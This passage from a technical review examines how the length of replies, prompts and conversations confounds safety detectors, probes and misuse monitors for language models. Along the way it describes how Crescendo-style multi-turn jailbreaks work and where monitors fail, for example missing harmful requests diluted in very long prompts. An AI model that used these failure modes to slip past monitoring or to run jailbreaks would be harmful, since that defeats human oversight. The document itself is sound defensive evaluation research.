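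The differences between models fit this explanation. The earlier comparison of 16 models' refusals found that Llama 3.1 models mostly decline and say nothing more, so their refusals are much shorter than their answers. The difference in length would be smaller for models that explain themselves or offer an alternative when they refuse. This could be why length reached only 0.640 to 0.710 on the other three families, although their labels may also depend less on refusal.

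The length baseline shows that the persona-shift label is a poor test of whether a probe recognises harmful behaviour. A detector could score 0.995 on Llama without any information about harm, so a high score there from any method would be hard to interpret. The baseline beats the probe, but this doesn't prove that the probe relies on length. The length regression has an advantage because it uses the finished reply, while the probe's score depends on the prompt.

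### A gate for length

Li and colleagues had planned for this kind of problem. Before their final runs, they fixed a list of eleven checks, which they call gates. Eight test whether a probe's predictions are valid, including on kinds of harm it was not trained on, on natural conversations and on paraphrased prompts. Two concern causal claims about the model's internals, and the last measures how far an attacker with access to the activations can lower the score.

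One of the eight is a length gate. The researcher computes the probe's AUROC on all the examples, then computes it again on the same positive examples and a set of negative examples of similar length. The probe passes if the two figures are within 5 points of each other, so a fall from 0.85 to 0.82 would pass but a fall to 0.72 would not. The original plan excluded a probe altogether if the difference was more than 10 points.

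A probe can therefore pass with performance that is stable but poor. For example, a probe that scored 0.58 on all the examples and 0.57 on the matched ones would pass. Matching also works only where the two groups overlap in length. Response length has an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama, so hardly any failures are as long as the typical success, and a matched comparison would rest on a small and unusual set of replies.

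The study marked the length gate "partial", its verdict for mixed evidence or incomplete coverage, mainly because of the persona-shift result on Llama and a correlation across 36 combinations of scenario and model. The difference between probe and comparator tended to be larger when prompts were longer, regardless of which performed better (correlation 0.371, p = 0.026). This is a reason for caution about prompt length but only weak evidence about reply length. The p-value probably overstates the evidence because the same models and requests recur across the combinations.

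Even the best single result, for Qwen3 in the test-framing scenario, had only partial length coverage. The study's older rules allowed a probe with a partial verdict to be a candidate to replace the behavioural comparator. Li and colleagues now say that full validation requires passing every required gate, and three of the eight predictive gates were partial.

The other gates might not catch a length effect. One retrains the probe on shuffled labels, so it has the same weakness as an ordinary permutation test. Another replaces words with synonyms, which barely changes the length of a text.

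### Subtracting what length predicts

The length gate also accepted a second method, residualisation, which predicts a detector's score from length and keeps only the part that length does not predict. Li and colleagues used a cross-fitted version, so that no example helps to set its own correction:

1. Divide the examples into five parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside. On the other four, fit a linear regression that predicts the probe's score from the number of words and characters in the reply.
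3. Use the regression to predict the score of every example in the fold set aside.
4. Subtract the predicted score from the real one. The remainder is the residual.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every fold has been set aside once.
6. Compute the AUROC of the residuals against the true labels.

Suppose the regression predicts a probe score of 0.20 plus 0.001 for each word. A 300-word reply has a predicted score of 0.50, so if the probe gave it 0.60, its residual is 0.10. A 20-word reply has a predicted score of 0.22, so if the probe gave it 0.35, its residual is 0.13. The longer reply has the higher probe score, but the shorter one ranks first by residual.

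The subtraction changes very little on some detectors. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) scores a text by adding up a number for each of its tokens, so longer answers tend to get more extreme scores. Removing the effect of length changed the AUROC for single answers by at most 0.01 in every comparison except one. The exception compared a generator that loved owls with one given no prompt, and its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

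The raw gap in the persona-shift table compares the probe and response length as separate detectors. On Llama, length was the better predictor of the label, though it can only be used once the reply is complete. The residualised AUROC measures whether the probe's score still tracks the label after the part predictable from length is removed. A probe can therefore score 26.7 points below length and still contain information that length lacks, or score 2.5 points above length while overlapping heavily with it. Li and colleagues state that Mistral's 2.5 points are a raw gap and do not establish a residualised gain. Measuring how much the probe adds to a model that already uses length requires a third calculation.

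Residualisation can also remove too much. Suppose 190 of 200 successes are long and 190 of 200 failures are short, and a probe flags 70% of the successes and 30% of the failures, regardless of length.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.95 |
| Probe | 0.70 |
| Probe, among long replies only | 0.70 |
| Probe, among short replies only | 0.70 |
| Probe, after subtracting what length predicts | 0.51 |

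This probe works equally well on long and short replies, so its performance does not come from length. Yet residualising its scores against length lowers the AUROC almost to chance. The probe flags 68% of the long replies and 32% of the short ones because most long replies are successes. The regression attributes this difference to length and subtracts it, which removes nearly all of the probe's real signal. The problem gets worse as the link between length and label gets stronger, so a residualised AUROC near 0.5 on the Llama data would not have shown that the probe was relying on length.

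A linear regression can also remove too little of the effect of length. If every success is 200 words long and the failures are split evenly between 100 and 300 words, a detector that flags replies of about 200 words separates them perfectly using only length. But the best straight line through its scores plotted against length is flat, so subtracting that line leaves the residualised AUROC at 1. Althoubi cites an earlier warning that a linear correction may not be enough for multi-step reasoning, where length and uncertainty can have a more complicated relationship.

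Refusing shortens a model's reply, so adjusting for length also partly adjusts for the refusal. A researcher can avoid this by setting the length in advance. Han (2026) did so in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, which studied a model trained to write more concisely. The training cut the median reply from at least 1,329 characters to 152. It also reduced by about 22 percentage points how often the model gave standard investment warnings, such as that the customer could lose money.

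Han then compared the original and retrained models at assigned lengths. The difference in warnings shrank to between 3 and 5 points at 400 characters or more, and was indistinguishable from zero at 200 or fewer. Most of the loss in warnings therefore came from shorter responses. Han could not confirm which model had produced each set of responses here, so the exact figures are less certain than the design. An equivalent test for a misuse detector would have the model give refusals and answers of the same set length, then check whether the detector still separates them.

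### Reading before the model replies

A detector can avoid measuring the reply by reading the model's activations before the reply begins. In a later study, Li and colleagues trained new probes to do this. They used logistic regression to predict whether the response would be unsafe from the activations of one fixed layer at the last token of the prompt. A response counted as unsafe if at least three of four other models classified it as unsafe.

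The new study used the scenario in which requests may look like part of a test, and it fixed two faults in the earlier data. The text around each request had included an item number that correlated with the label, so a probe could have learned the number. The same requests had also appeared in both the training and test sets, a fault similar to the one that led Zhang's group to withdraw its probe result. Li and colleagues gave every item the same number and split the data by content group, so that all copies of a request were in either the training set or the test set. The 1,000 examples for each model contained 700 distinct requests.

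| Model | Unsafe responses | AUROC, all requests (95% interval) | AUROC, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 0.983 (0.967–0.995) | 0.973 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 0.889 (0.807–0.947) | 0.850 |
| Mistral 7B | 174 | 0.899 (0.859–0.932) | 0.810 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52 | 0.938 (0.904–0.966) | 0.898 |

The last column, which covers only harmful requests, is the more demanding test. Half of all the requests were harmful, and a classifier that only recognised harmful requests would do fairly well on the full set, since harmless requests rarely lead to unsafe responses. If all 49 of Llama's unsafe responses followed harmful requests, such a classifier would flag all of them, along with 451 of the 951 safe responses, for an AUROC of 0.763. Among harmful requests alone, its AUROC would be 0.5, because it would give them all the same score. The probe's AUROC of 0.973 on that subset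 shows that it predicts something about the response beyond whether the request was harmful.

In one example, a user asked Llama for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model declined in one sentence. A second probe, trained to recognise harmful requests, scored the prompt 0.998, while the probe trained on responses scored it 0.069.

The 0.983 doesn't overturn the persona-shift result, because the two come from different scenarios with different labels. The new probe also learned directly from judged responses, while the older score combined estimates of harm and refusal. The new method scored lower, at 0.808, when Llama completed the prompt as plain text instead of replying in its usual chat format. The responses and their labels changed too, so the drop can't be attributed to the format alone.

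The probe reads activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of its reply, so it can't score well by measuring the reply's length, its generation time or the wording of a refusal. Length-only baselines and detectors that read the whole reply do not have this protection.

The label still comes from the finished reply, though, so the reply's length can influence it. The model may already be set to refuse by the end of the prompt. It then writes a short refusal, which the judges mark safe. A probe that detects the coming refusal will predict the safe label correctly, and its score will also correlate with the reply's length, even though the reply is not part of its input. Most of the safe responses to harmful requests are probably refusals, so much of the 0.973 may come from predicting refusals.

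Predicting refusal is useful to a provider, since a harmful request that the model will refuse needs less urgent attention than one it will answer. But it is a different ability from distinguishing harmful answers from harmless ones. To separate the two, a researcher could test the probe only on requests that the model answered. This study has too few unsafe responses for that test, 49 from Llama and 42 from Qwen, and the length of an answer could still sway the judges.

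Waiting for the reply to begin seems to improve the probe little. In their earlier data, Li and colleagues also read activations at the first token of the reply and averaged them over the first eight tokens. For the three families with repeated runs, using the best reading from the reply instead of the best from the prompt changed the AUROC for behaviour by between −0.003 and +0.009. Eight tokens are often enough to recognise a refusal, so the prompt activations may already have contained most of that information. However, the numbering fault in the earlier data could have helped the probe at every position and hidden a real difference.

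The researchers also tested probes on 800 prompts from an outside source, half of them unsafe. Without further training, the probes distinguished the unsafe prompts from the rest with an AUROC between 0.873 and 0.886, while a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.607. The prompts were labeled by whether the request was unsafe, not the response. The result therefore suggests that the probes can detect harmful requests in new data, but it doesn't show whether they can also predict unsafe responses there.

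Reading the activations early does not control for prompt length, because the model has already processed the whole prompt and its activations may well reflect how long it is. A probe of this kind still needs a check, such as shuffling labels among prompts of similar length.

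## Conversation length in multi-turn jailbreak data

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages so that no single message looks bad enough to refuse. Length can also mean the number of turns, each made up of one user message and one reply. That number depends on when the attacker stops, and an attacker who gets the forbidden answer on the third turn has little reason to send a fourth message.

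Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, tested whether the early course of a conversation can predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. Their first classifiers scored almost perfectly, but they traced nearly all of that performance to the number of turns.

### Predicting which attacks succeed

The dataset has 7,525 conversations generated with Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocuous questions and moves step by step towards the forbidden request. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the attacker's messages. The four targets were GPT-OSS 120B, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. After each reply, GPT-OSS 120B rated how fully the reply met the attacker's objective, on a scale from 0 to 1.

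Each conversation is labeled by whether the attack succeeded. Overall, 69.6% of attacks did, with rates ranging from 48% against GPT-OSS 120B to 81% against Qwen. Every conversation in the data is an attack, so "detection" here means predicting which attacks will work. Even a perfect score would not show that the classifier could find attacks in ordinary traffic. Since every attacker wants something forbidden, the label is closer to marking harmful responses than harmful requests.

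An attack ended and counted as a success the first time a rating passed 0.8. Otherwise it ran to the eight-turn limit and counted as a failure, so every failed attack has exactly eight turns, while successful ones averaged 3.3. When the target refused a message, the attacker could withdraw it and try another, up to twice, but the recorded conversations leave out the withdrawn exchanges.

The rule "fewer than eight turns means success" is right about every failure and misses only the successes that came on the last turn. Its AUROC is

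1 − (share of successes that took eight turns) / 2

If that share were 2%, the turn count alone would score 0.99.

A live monitor can't apply this rule, because nobody knows the final number of turns until the conversation ends, but it can use the number of turns so far. An attack still running after several turns is less likely to succeed than a new one, at least under this stopping rule.

### Why deleting the turn count changed nothing

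Ozmen and Majumdar converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text, so that a conversation becomes a path from one point to the next. They did this once with a lexical encoder based on word frequencies and once with a semantic encoder, which is a neural network. They computed features of each path and trained two kinds of classifier on them, logistic regression and gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees).

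With the turn count among the features, the AUROC was 0.991. Without it, the AUROC was still 0.991. Taken alone, this could look like evidence that the classifiers did not need length. In fact another feature, path length, had replaced the turn count:

path length = distance from message 1 to message 2 + distance from message 2 to message 3 + … + distance to the last message

Path length is the sum of the distances between consecutive messages. A failed attack has 16 messages and so 15 distances, while a three-turn success has six messages and five distances. If the typical distance is about the same in both, the failed attack's path is about three times as long. Turn count was the most important feature when the classifiers had it, and path length was the most important when they did not.

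Deleting path length as well would not have removed the information about conversation length. The features also include displacement, which is the distance between the first and last messages, and velocity, which is displacement divided by the number of messages, so dividing displacement by velocity gives the number of messages exactly. Deleting a feature shows only whether a classifier needs that feature, since the same information may be available from others.

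An effective control for length has to change the comparison so that length no longer predicts the label. The length-stratified permutation test would be of little use here, because every conversation with fewer than eight turns is a success and shuffling identical labels changes nothing. Matching complete conversations by length fails for the same reason, since only the few successes on turn eight have failures of the same length.

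The point at which researchers take a measurement can also reveal length. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, studied classifiers that predict whether an AI agent will fail at a task. They rebuilt a published classifier that reads the first 25% of each run. That is 10 turns of a 40-turn run but 2 turns of an 8-turn run, so the amount of text reveals the run's final length. The classifier's AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark, but 0.566 when it read a fixed number of turns that was similar on average. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614.

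### Cutting every conversation to six turns

To remove the difference in turn count, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations that reached at least six turns and cut each one to its first six. This left 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9% were successes. They repeated each test with 10 random seeds.

| Encoder | Logistic regression AUROC | Gradient boosting AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.672 | 0.653 |
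| Lexical | 0.700 | 0.680 |

The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.02, so the differences between encoders are hard to distinguish from noise, but all four results are well above chance. At the default threshold, only 29% to 32% of the attacks that the classifiers predicted would succeed actually did.

The number of words could still explain these scores, even though the number of turns can't. Failed attacks probably contain more short refusals, which could change both the embeddings and the distances between them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the amount of text can matter even when the number of turns is the same. In one of their datasets, a baseline that used little more than the running token count beat the best probe of the model's activations by 0.029 to 0.093 after one, three, five and ten turns. That baseline fell to chance when they compared only repeated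 attempts at the same task, so it had mostly been identifying hard tasks.

Some target models may be harder to jailbreak than others, which could raise the jailbreak scores in a similar way. If each target faced the same number of attacks, ranking attacks in the full dataset only by the overall success rate against their target would give an AUROC of about 0.66. Success rates may differ less between targets among the longer attacks. The path includes the target's replies, so its features may help identify the target, but it is unclear how well. Ozmen and Majumdar do not report separate results for each target.

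The attack objectives may also differ in difficulty. Each appears in at least two attacks, so a random split can put attacks with the same objective in both the training and test sets. In the agent study, a predictor that used only the failure rate of other attempts at the same task reached an AUROC of 0.945 across tasks and 0.500 within them. An equivalent test for jailbreaks would compare successful and failed attacks with the same objective and target.

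### Which attacks survive the cut

The six-turn rule keeps every failure, because all failures have eight turns, but only about 640 of roughly 5,240 successes (12%). This selection alone lowers the success rate from 69.6% to 21.9%.

The remaining successes are unusual. Most successful attacks were over well before turn six, so these came from attackers who made slow progress or targets that held out for longer. A feature that identifies slow successes may not identify fast ones, and it can even point the wrong way. In this invented set of 1,000 attacks, half change topic quickly and half slowly:

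| | Succeeds before turn 6 | Succeeds on turn 6 or later | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast topic change | 400 | 10 | 90 |
| Slow topic change | 250 | 100 | 150 |

Fast attacks succeed more often than slow ones overall, at 82% compared with 70%. Among attacks that reach turn six, however, only 10% of the fast ones succeed, compared with 40% of the slow ones. The rule "slow means success" has an AUROC of 0.64 in the six-turn group but 0.42 in the full set, so a researcher who saw only the six-turn group would adopt a rule that does worse than guessing on new attacks.

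Medical researchers face a similar trade-off when they include only patients who are still alive at a chosen date (the landmark). Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, use the example of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Winners have to live long enough to receive the prize, so a simple comparison favours them. Excluding every scientist who died before 75 reduces that advantage but creates a new bias. If the prize does prolong life, some winners reach 75 only because of it, and they are more likely than the other survivors to have another cause of death. Reaching turn six is a similar condition, since an attack gets there only if it has not yet succeeded.

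### What the first few turns predict

The cut may also leave a leak at the end of the conversation. If an attack succeeded on turn six, the judge rated its sixth reply above 0.8, a rating that no sixth reply in a failed attack has. A classifier that reads all six turns can therefore recognise a success that has already happened.

Ozmen and Majumdar retrained the classifiers on shorter versions of the same 2,926 conversations, removing one turn at a time from the end. They ran the guard model Llama Guard 4 on the same text.

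| Turns kept | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.682 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.659 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.622 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.651 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.586 | 0.488 |

Removing the sixth turn lowered the logistic regression's AUROC by 0.029, and removing each further turn lowered it by about another 0.02. If the classifier had mainly been recognising jailbreaks that had already succeeded, the first drop should have been much larger than the rest. Most of the signal therefore does not depend on the last turn, although these figures come from a single seed and the noise could hide a small leak.

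Every row uses the same conversations, so differences in score between prefixes can't come from some attacks dropping out. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the same check on 63,657 agent runs that all reached at least ten turns. With the set of runs fixed, the AUROC in comparisons within the same task rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

The two-turn result still doesn't show how well a monitor would do at turn two. To build that test set, the researchers had to know which attacks would reach turn six, and a live monitor wouldn't have that information. In *Temporal bias in case-control design*, Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) showed how much a related use of future information can affect results. They trained models to predict childbirth from insurance records taken three months before delivery. The models did well on test records chosen the same way, but their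 performance collapsed when they had to predict from January's records who would give birth that year.

A fairer test at turn two would include every attack still running and predict its outcome from the first two turns. All conversations would again have the same length, but the test would leave out only the attacks that had already succeeded, for which a warning would come too late.

### The comparison with Llama Guard

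When given four turns or fewer, Llama Guard performed no better than chance, while the path classifiers still did better than chance. Ozmen and Majumdar present this as a weakness of content-based filters, although they note that such filters are designed to detect harm rather than intent.

The comparison favours the path classifiers in two ways. They were trained on conversations labelled by eventual success, while Llama Guard was not. Both successful and failed attacks can also contain unsafe requests, so a guard model that correctly flagged every attack would have an AUROC of 0.5 here. Llama Guard's largest drop, 0.053, occurred when the sixth turn was removed. This fits its purpose, since that turn contains the forbidden content in some of the successful attacks.

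Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, drew a similar conclusion about Llama Guard 3, an earlier version. It scored below 0.5 at separating attacks from ordinary conversations when given only the user's messages. They attribute this to a mismatch between the test and the guard's purpose, because the harmful content often appears only in the reply.

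### Splitting the score into length and shape

Ozmen and Majumdar also estimated how much of the original performance came from length and how much from shape, meaning the path features that remain informative when all conversations have the same number of turns. Their formula is

AUROC = Φ(√((length² + shape²) / 2))

Here "length" and "shape" are the distances between successes and failures on each component, measured in standard deviations. Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. The formula assumes that both components are normally distributed, with the same spread for successes and failures, and independent of each other within each group.

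The calculation has three steps:

1. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a total separation of 3.35.
2. An AUROC of 0.700, the best six-turn result, corresponds to a shape separation of 0.74.
3. The length separation is √(3.35² − 0.74²) = 3.27, and its share of the squared total is 95.1%.

The 95.1% figure is less informative than it looks. The same two results amount to a 59% loss when performance is measured by how far the AUROC exceeds 0.5, which fell from 0.491 to 0.200.

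The assumptions also fit the data poorly. Every failure has exactly eight turns, so turn count does not vary among failures. The 0.991 comes from all 7,525 attacks, but the 0.700 comes from a group with unusually slow successes, so the shape separation in the full set could be larger or smaller than 0.74.

Ozmen and Majumdar say that the formula predicts the drop in performance, but they calculated the length separation from the AUROCs before and after it. A turn-count baseline could test the formula independently, because a length separation of 3.27 implies that length alone should score an AUROC of about 0.990.

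They also derive an upper limit on a single feature's error rate to explain why a short prefix may be enough. With a separation of 0.74, that limit is about 93%. Random guessing between two equally common outcomes is wrong only 50% of the time, so the limit does not explain the two-turn result.

### Adding benign conversations

Testing whether a detector can find attacks in ordinary traffic requires benign conversations, and their length matters too. Sheta and colleagues tested GradSafe, a detector that computes how a model's parameters would have to change to make it answer "Sure", then compares this with the typical change for unsafe prompts. They compared its scores on 537 attacks written by people with its scores on two benign sets. One had 183 synthetic conversations on topics such as cooking and travel, mostly two turns long. The other had 2,000 real conversations from the WildChat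 collection, sampled to match the attacks in number of turns.

When the detector read three user messages at a time, its AUROC was 0.98 against the synthetic conversations and 0.76 against the real ones. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. The real conversations differed in both content and length, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop in AUROC. Testing against synthetic conversations with the same lengths as the attacks would separate the two effects.

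Length matching also has to be repeated for each kind of attack. Sheta and colleagues reused the WildChat sample as the benign comparison for 149 successful Crescendo attacks. The attacks averaged 3.13 turns, while 1,260 of the 2,000 benign conversations had four or more. The AUROC fell to 0.305, so the detector tended to rank attacks below benign conversations. The detector keeps the highest score from any part of a conversation, which gives longer conversations more chances to score highly. This can't be the whole explanation, because scoring all the user messages together once gave a similar AUROC of 0.316.

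Other researchers fix the number of turns when they build the data. In *Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures*, Kumar and Cummings (2026) used five questions in every set, deceptive or benign. Their classifier caught 89% of the deceptive sets, even when it saw only three questions from each. Turn count could not have helped the classifier, but topic could have, because the deceptive sets were all about building a bomb and most of the benign ones came from general conversations. Several features also measured the questions' positions relative to the target topic.

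*SafeDream* (2026) controls for topic as well as length. It pairs each attack with a benign conversation, written by GPT-4o, on the same subject and with a similar number of turns. But a different system of AI agents wrote the attacks, so a classifier could still tell the two groups apart by writing style.

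## Monitors that score long inputs and outputs

Researchers can cut finished conversations to the same number of turns, but a live monitor has to handle texts of any length. Many monitors score each token, sentence or message separately and raise an alert when any score crosses a threshold. A longer text therefore has more chances to set off an alert, whatever it contains, as with GradSafe's maximum score.

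### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability p, and errors on different pieces are independent. The chance that it correctly leaves all n pieces alone is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a monitor flags a text whenever it flags any piece of it, and each harmless piece has an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, a harmless text of 100 pieces has a 9.5% chance of being flagged and one of 1,000 pieces has a 63% chance. To keep the chance at 5% for 1,000 pieces, the monitor could flag only about one harmless piece in 19,500.

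Scores for neighbouring tokens are rarely independent, because the tokens share most of their context. Positive correlation concentrates the false alarms in fewer texts. In each row of this invented table, the monitor wrongly flags an average of one piece in 1,000:

| How the errors behave | Texts of 100 pieces flagged | Texts of 1,000 pieces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.5% | 63.2% |
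| Identical in runs of ten pieces | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| One text in 100 has a 10% error rate, the rest have none | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Identical throughout each text | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A false positive rate per token therefore doesn't determine how many conversations a monitor will interrupt. Developers have to measure that on whole conversations.

Accumulation can also inflate an AUROC. Suppose a monitor gives every token a random number and scores each text by its highest number. The highest number across both texts is equally likely to fall on any token, so the monitor ranks a text of *a* tokens above a text of *b* tokens with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*). For the 221-token answer and 12-token refusal used earlier, that probability is 221 / 233, or 0.95, so a monitor with no information about content could appear to separate harmful answers from refusals very well.

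Choosing the threshold on whole conversations controls the average false alarm rate, but not the rate at each length. If half of the harmless conversations have 20 pieces and half have 500, and each piece has an independent 0.0002 probability of being wrongly flagged, the overall false alarm rate is 5%. The rate is 0.4% for the short conversations and 9.5% for the long ones.

### Recall and false positives by length

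Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, reported both error rates by length for two monitors that read a model's activations as it writes. Their own monitor, TRACE, estimates a hazard for each token, which is the probability that the reply becomes harmful there if it was not harmful before. It combines the hazards into a running risk:

risk after t tokens = 1 − (1 − hazard 1) × (1 − hazard 2) × … × (1 − hazard t)

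This is the false alarm formula with a separate rate for each token, and the risk can never fall. A constant hazard of 0.001 would push the risk past 0.5 at token 693. The average hazard has to stay under about 0.00034 to keep the risk below 0.5 for a harmless reply of 2,048 tokens, the longest in the study. TRACE is trained on the final risk and the label of the whole reply, so training penalises hazards that add up to a false alarm.

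The other monitor, Kelp, keeps the highest score so far. The study tested both monitors on replies from three models to prompts from two collections, WildGuard and S-Eval. In all six combinations, Kelp had a higher false positive rate with the running maximum than with only the last token's score. On Qwen3 8B's replies to WildGuard prompts, the rate was 7.5% with the running maximum and 2.6% with the last token's score, as expected from accumulation. The false positive rates for TRACE's running risk and its score for completed replies were within one percentage point of each other, but TRACE learns those two scores separately.

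For the length analysis, Garg and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe validation replies. They sorted the harmful test replies by length and split them into quintiles, five groups of roughly equal size, then did the same for the safe replies. They measured recall, the share of harmful replies that the monitor caught, in each harmful quintile and the false positive rate in each safe quintile.

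| TRACE compared with Kelp, 30 comparisons | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on harmful replies | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate on safe replies | 11 | 11 | 8 |

TRACE's recall advantage therefore extends to shorter replies. On S-Eval, its recall was higher in 13 of 15 length quintiles and lower only in the longest one for Qwen. These counts don't show the size of the differences, though, and some groups are small. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 206 harmful replies to WildGuard prompts, or about 41 per quintile, so a single reply changes a quintile's recall by more than two percentage points.

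Both monitors made most of their S-Eval false positives on the longest fifth of safe replies, a pattern that an average over all lengths would not show.

### What separate sorting can't show

Separate sorting gives a fair comparison of two monitors, because both score the same replies in each group. It also shows how each error rate changes with length. It doesn't show whether either monitor can tell a harmful reply from a safe one of the same length, because the same quintile can cover very different lengths in the two groups. In this invented example, the "monitor" flags every reply longer than 240 tokens:

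| Quintile | Harmful replies: tokens | Flagged | Safe replies: tokens | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 250–400 | 100% | 10–30 | 0% |
| 2 | 401–600 | 100% | 31–60 | 0% |
| 3 | 601–800 | 100% | 61–100 | 0% |
| 4 | 801–1,000 | 100% | 101–240 | 0% |
| 5 (longest) | 1,001–1,500 | 100% | 241–900 | 100% |

The rule has perfect recall at every length and makes all its mistakes in the longest fifth of safe replies. Between 250 and 900 tokens, where harmful and safe replies overlap in length, it flags everything and so cannot distinguish them. Sorting both kinds of reply into the same token ranges would reveal this, although some ranges might contain too few replies of one kind.

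Accumulation is one plausible explanation for the S-Eval false positives. Another is that the longest safe replies are a different kind of text from the shorter ones. In a separate experiment, the three models refused between 50% and 85% of the S-Eval prompts whose original replies were safe. The shorter quintiles of safe replies may therefore be mostly refusals, while the longest contains detailed answers on sensitive subjects, which would be harder to classify at any length.

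The timing of the alerts suggests that the accumulation of chance alerts isn't the main source of recall. For InternLM3 8B on WildGuard, half of the harmful replies that Kelp caught triggered an alert within the first 3.7% of the reply. Chance alerts would be spread much more evenly. But the activations also carry information about the prompt, so an early alert may reflect a harmful request or particular keywords more than the content of the reply.

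### Setting the length of the input

Long and short texts in existing datasets usually differ in content too, but researchers can avoid this by building the inputs themselves. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) drew harmful and harmless sentences at random from three collections of hateful, offensive and toxic posts. They numbered the sentences, joined them into one prompt, and asked a model to list the harmful ones.

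Some tests used prompts of 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens, with harmful content making up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the prompt. Other tests placed the harmful sentences at the beginning, middle or end, or spread them throughout. Each setting had 128 random trials on each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Recall fell as the prompts grew longer, but this doesn't isolate the effect of length, because when the share of harmful sentences is fixed, a longer prompt also contains more of them to find. Ghorbanpour and Fraser therefore ran a second test that fixed the number of harmful sentences and added harmless ones. Recall still fell, so having more harmful sentences to list can't be the whole explanation. However, adding harmless sentences also reduced the harmful share. No design can vary length while holding both the number and the share of harmful sentences constant.

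In 1,500-token prompts where 25% of the sentences were harmful, Llama 3 8B found those sentences best at the beginning of the prompt and worst at the end. Mistral 7B did slightly better in the middle than at the beginning on two of the three collections. In long prompts, the models estimated the proportion of harmful sentences quite accurately, even though they often picked the wrong ones. A monitor could therefore estimate the overall level of harm roughly correctly but fail to identify which sentences are harmful.

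Judging one sentence at a time avoids this dilution, but false alarms accumulate again. On the toxic comments, Llama caught 98.4% of the toxic sentences when it judged each one alone. It also flagged 37.5% of all sentences, although only 10.8% were toxic, so it wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. If those errors were independent, a monitor that raised an alert for any flagged sentence would wrongly flag 97% of harmless ten-sentence texts.

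The size of the effect may not carry over to misuse monitors, because the prompts are lists of unrelated posts and offensive language differs from a request for forbidden help. Setting length, share and position separately would still work for those monitors.

### Probes trained on short prompts

The same choice between diluting a signal and accumulating false alarms arises inside a probe, which has to combine its token scores into one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were short. The researchers then tested the probes on prompts padded with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

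They built the harmful and harmless long prompts in similar ways, so length should do little to separate them. These are results for five ways of combining the scores:

| How the probe combines token scores | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
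| Sum of the highest scores from 20 scoring units | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The plain average fails on long prompts because the attack is a tiny part of the text. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 10 points above an ordinary token. The request raises the average by 5 points in a 100-token prompt but by less than 0.001 in a 900,000-token prompt. The plain-average probe missed only 13.7% of short attacks.

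Taking the maximum prevents this dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. The researchers also chose the thresholds using only short prompts, and a threshold suited to the highest of a few hundred scores may be far too low for the highest of 900,000. A higher threshold might have reduced the 82.1% false-alarm rate, but error rates measured at one threshold don't show how many attacks the probe would miss at a higher one. Small design changes also mattered, since a similar probe flagged only 7.8% of the harmless long prompts.

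The best compromise in the table averages scores over ten tokens before taking the maximum, so a single odd token has less effect but a harmful sentence can still stand out. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their further experiments.

The attention-weighted probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks, which contradicts their description of it as overtriggering on long prompts. When the probe was also trained on long prompts, it missed 1.3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, but training was 22 times as expensive.

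Classifiers that read the text can have the same weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted to judge each request, missed 11.4% of the short attacks and 55.4% of the long ones. The long attacks came from a different set of requests, so content may account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

### Where alerts fall in long agent sessions

A single verdict on a long conversation doesn't show whether the alert came at the right point. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested alert timing on 6,282 sessions in which an AI agent used software tools. The median session had about 19,000 tokens. A language model divided each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless.

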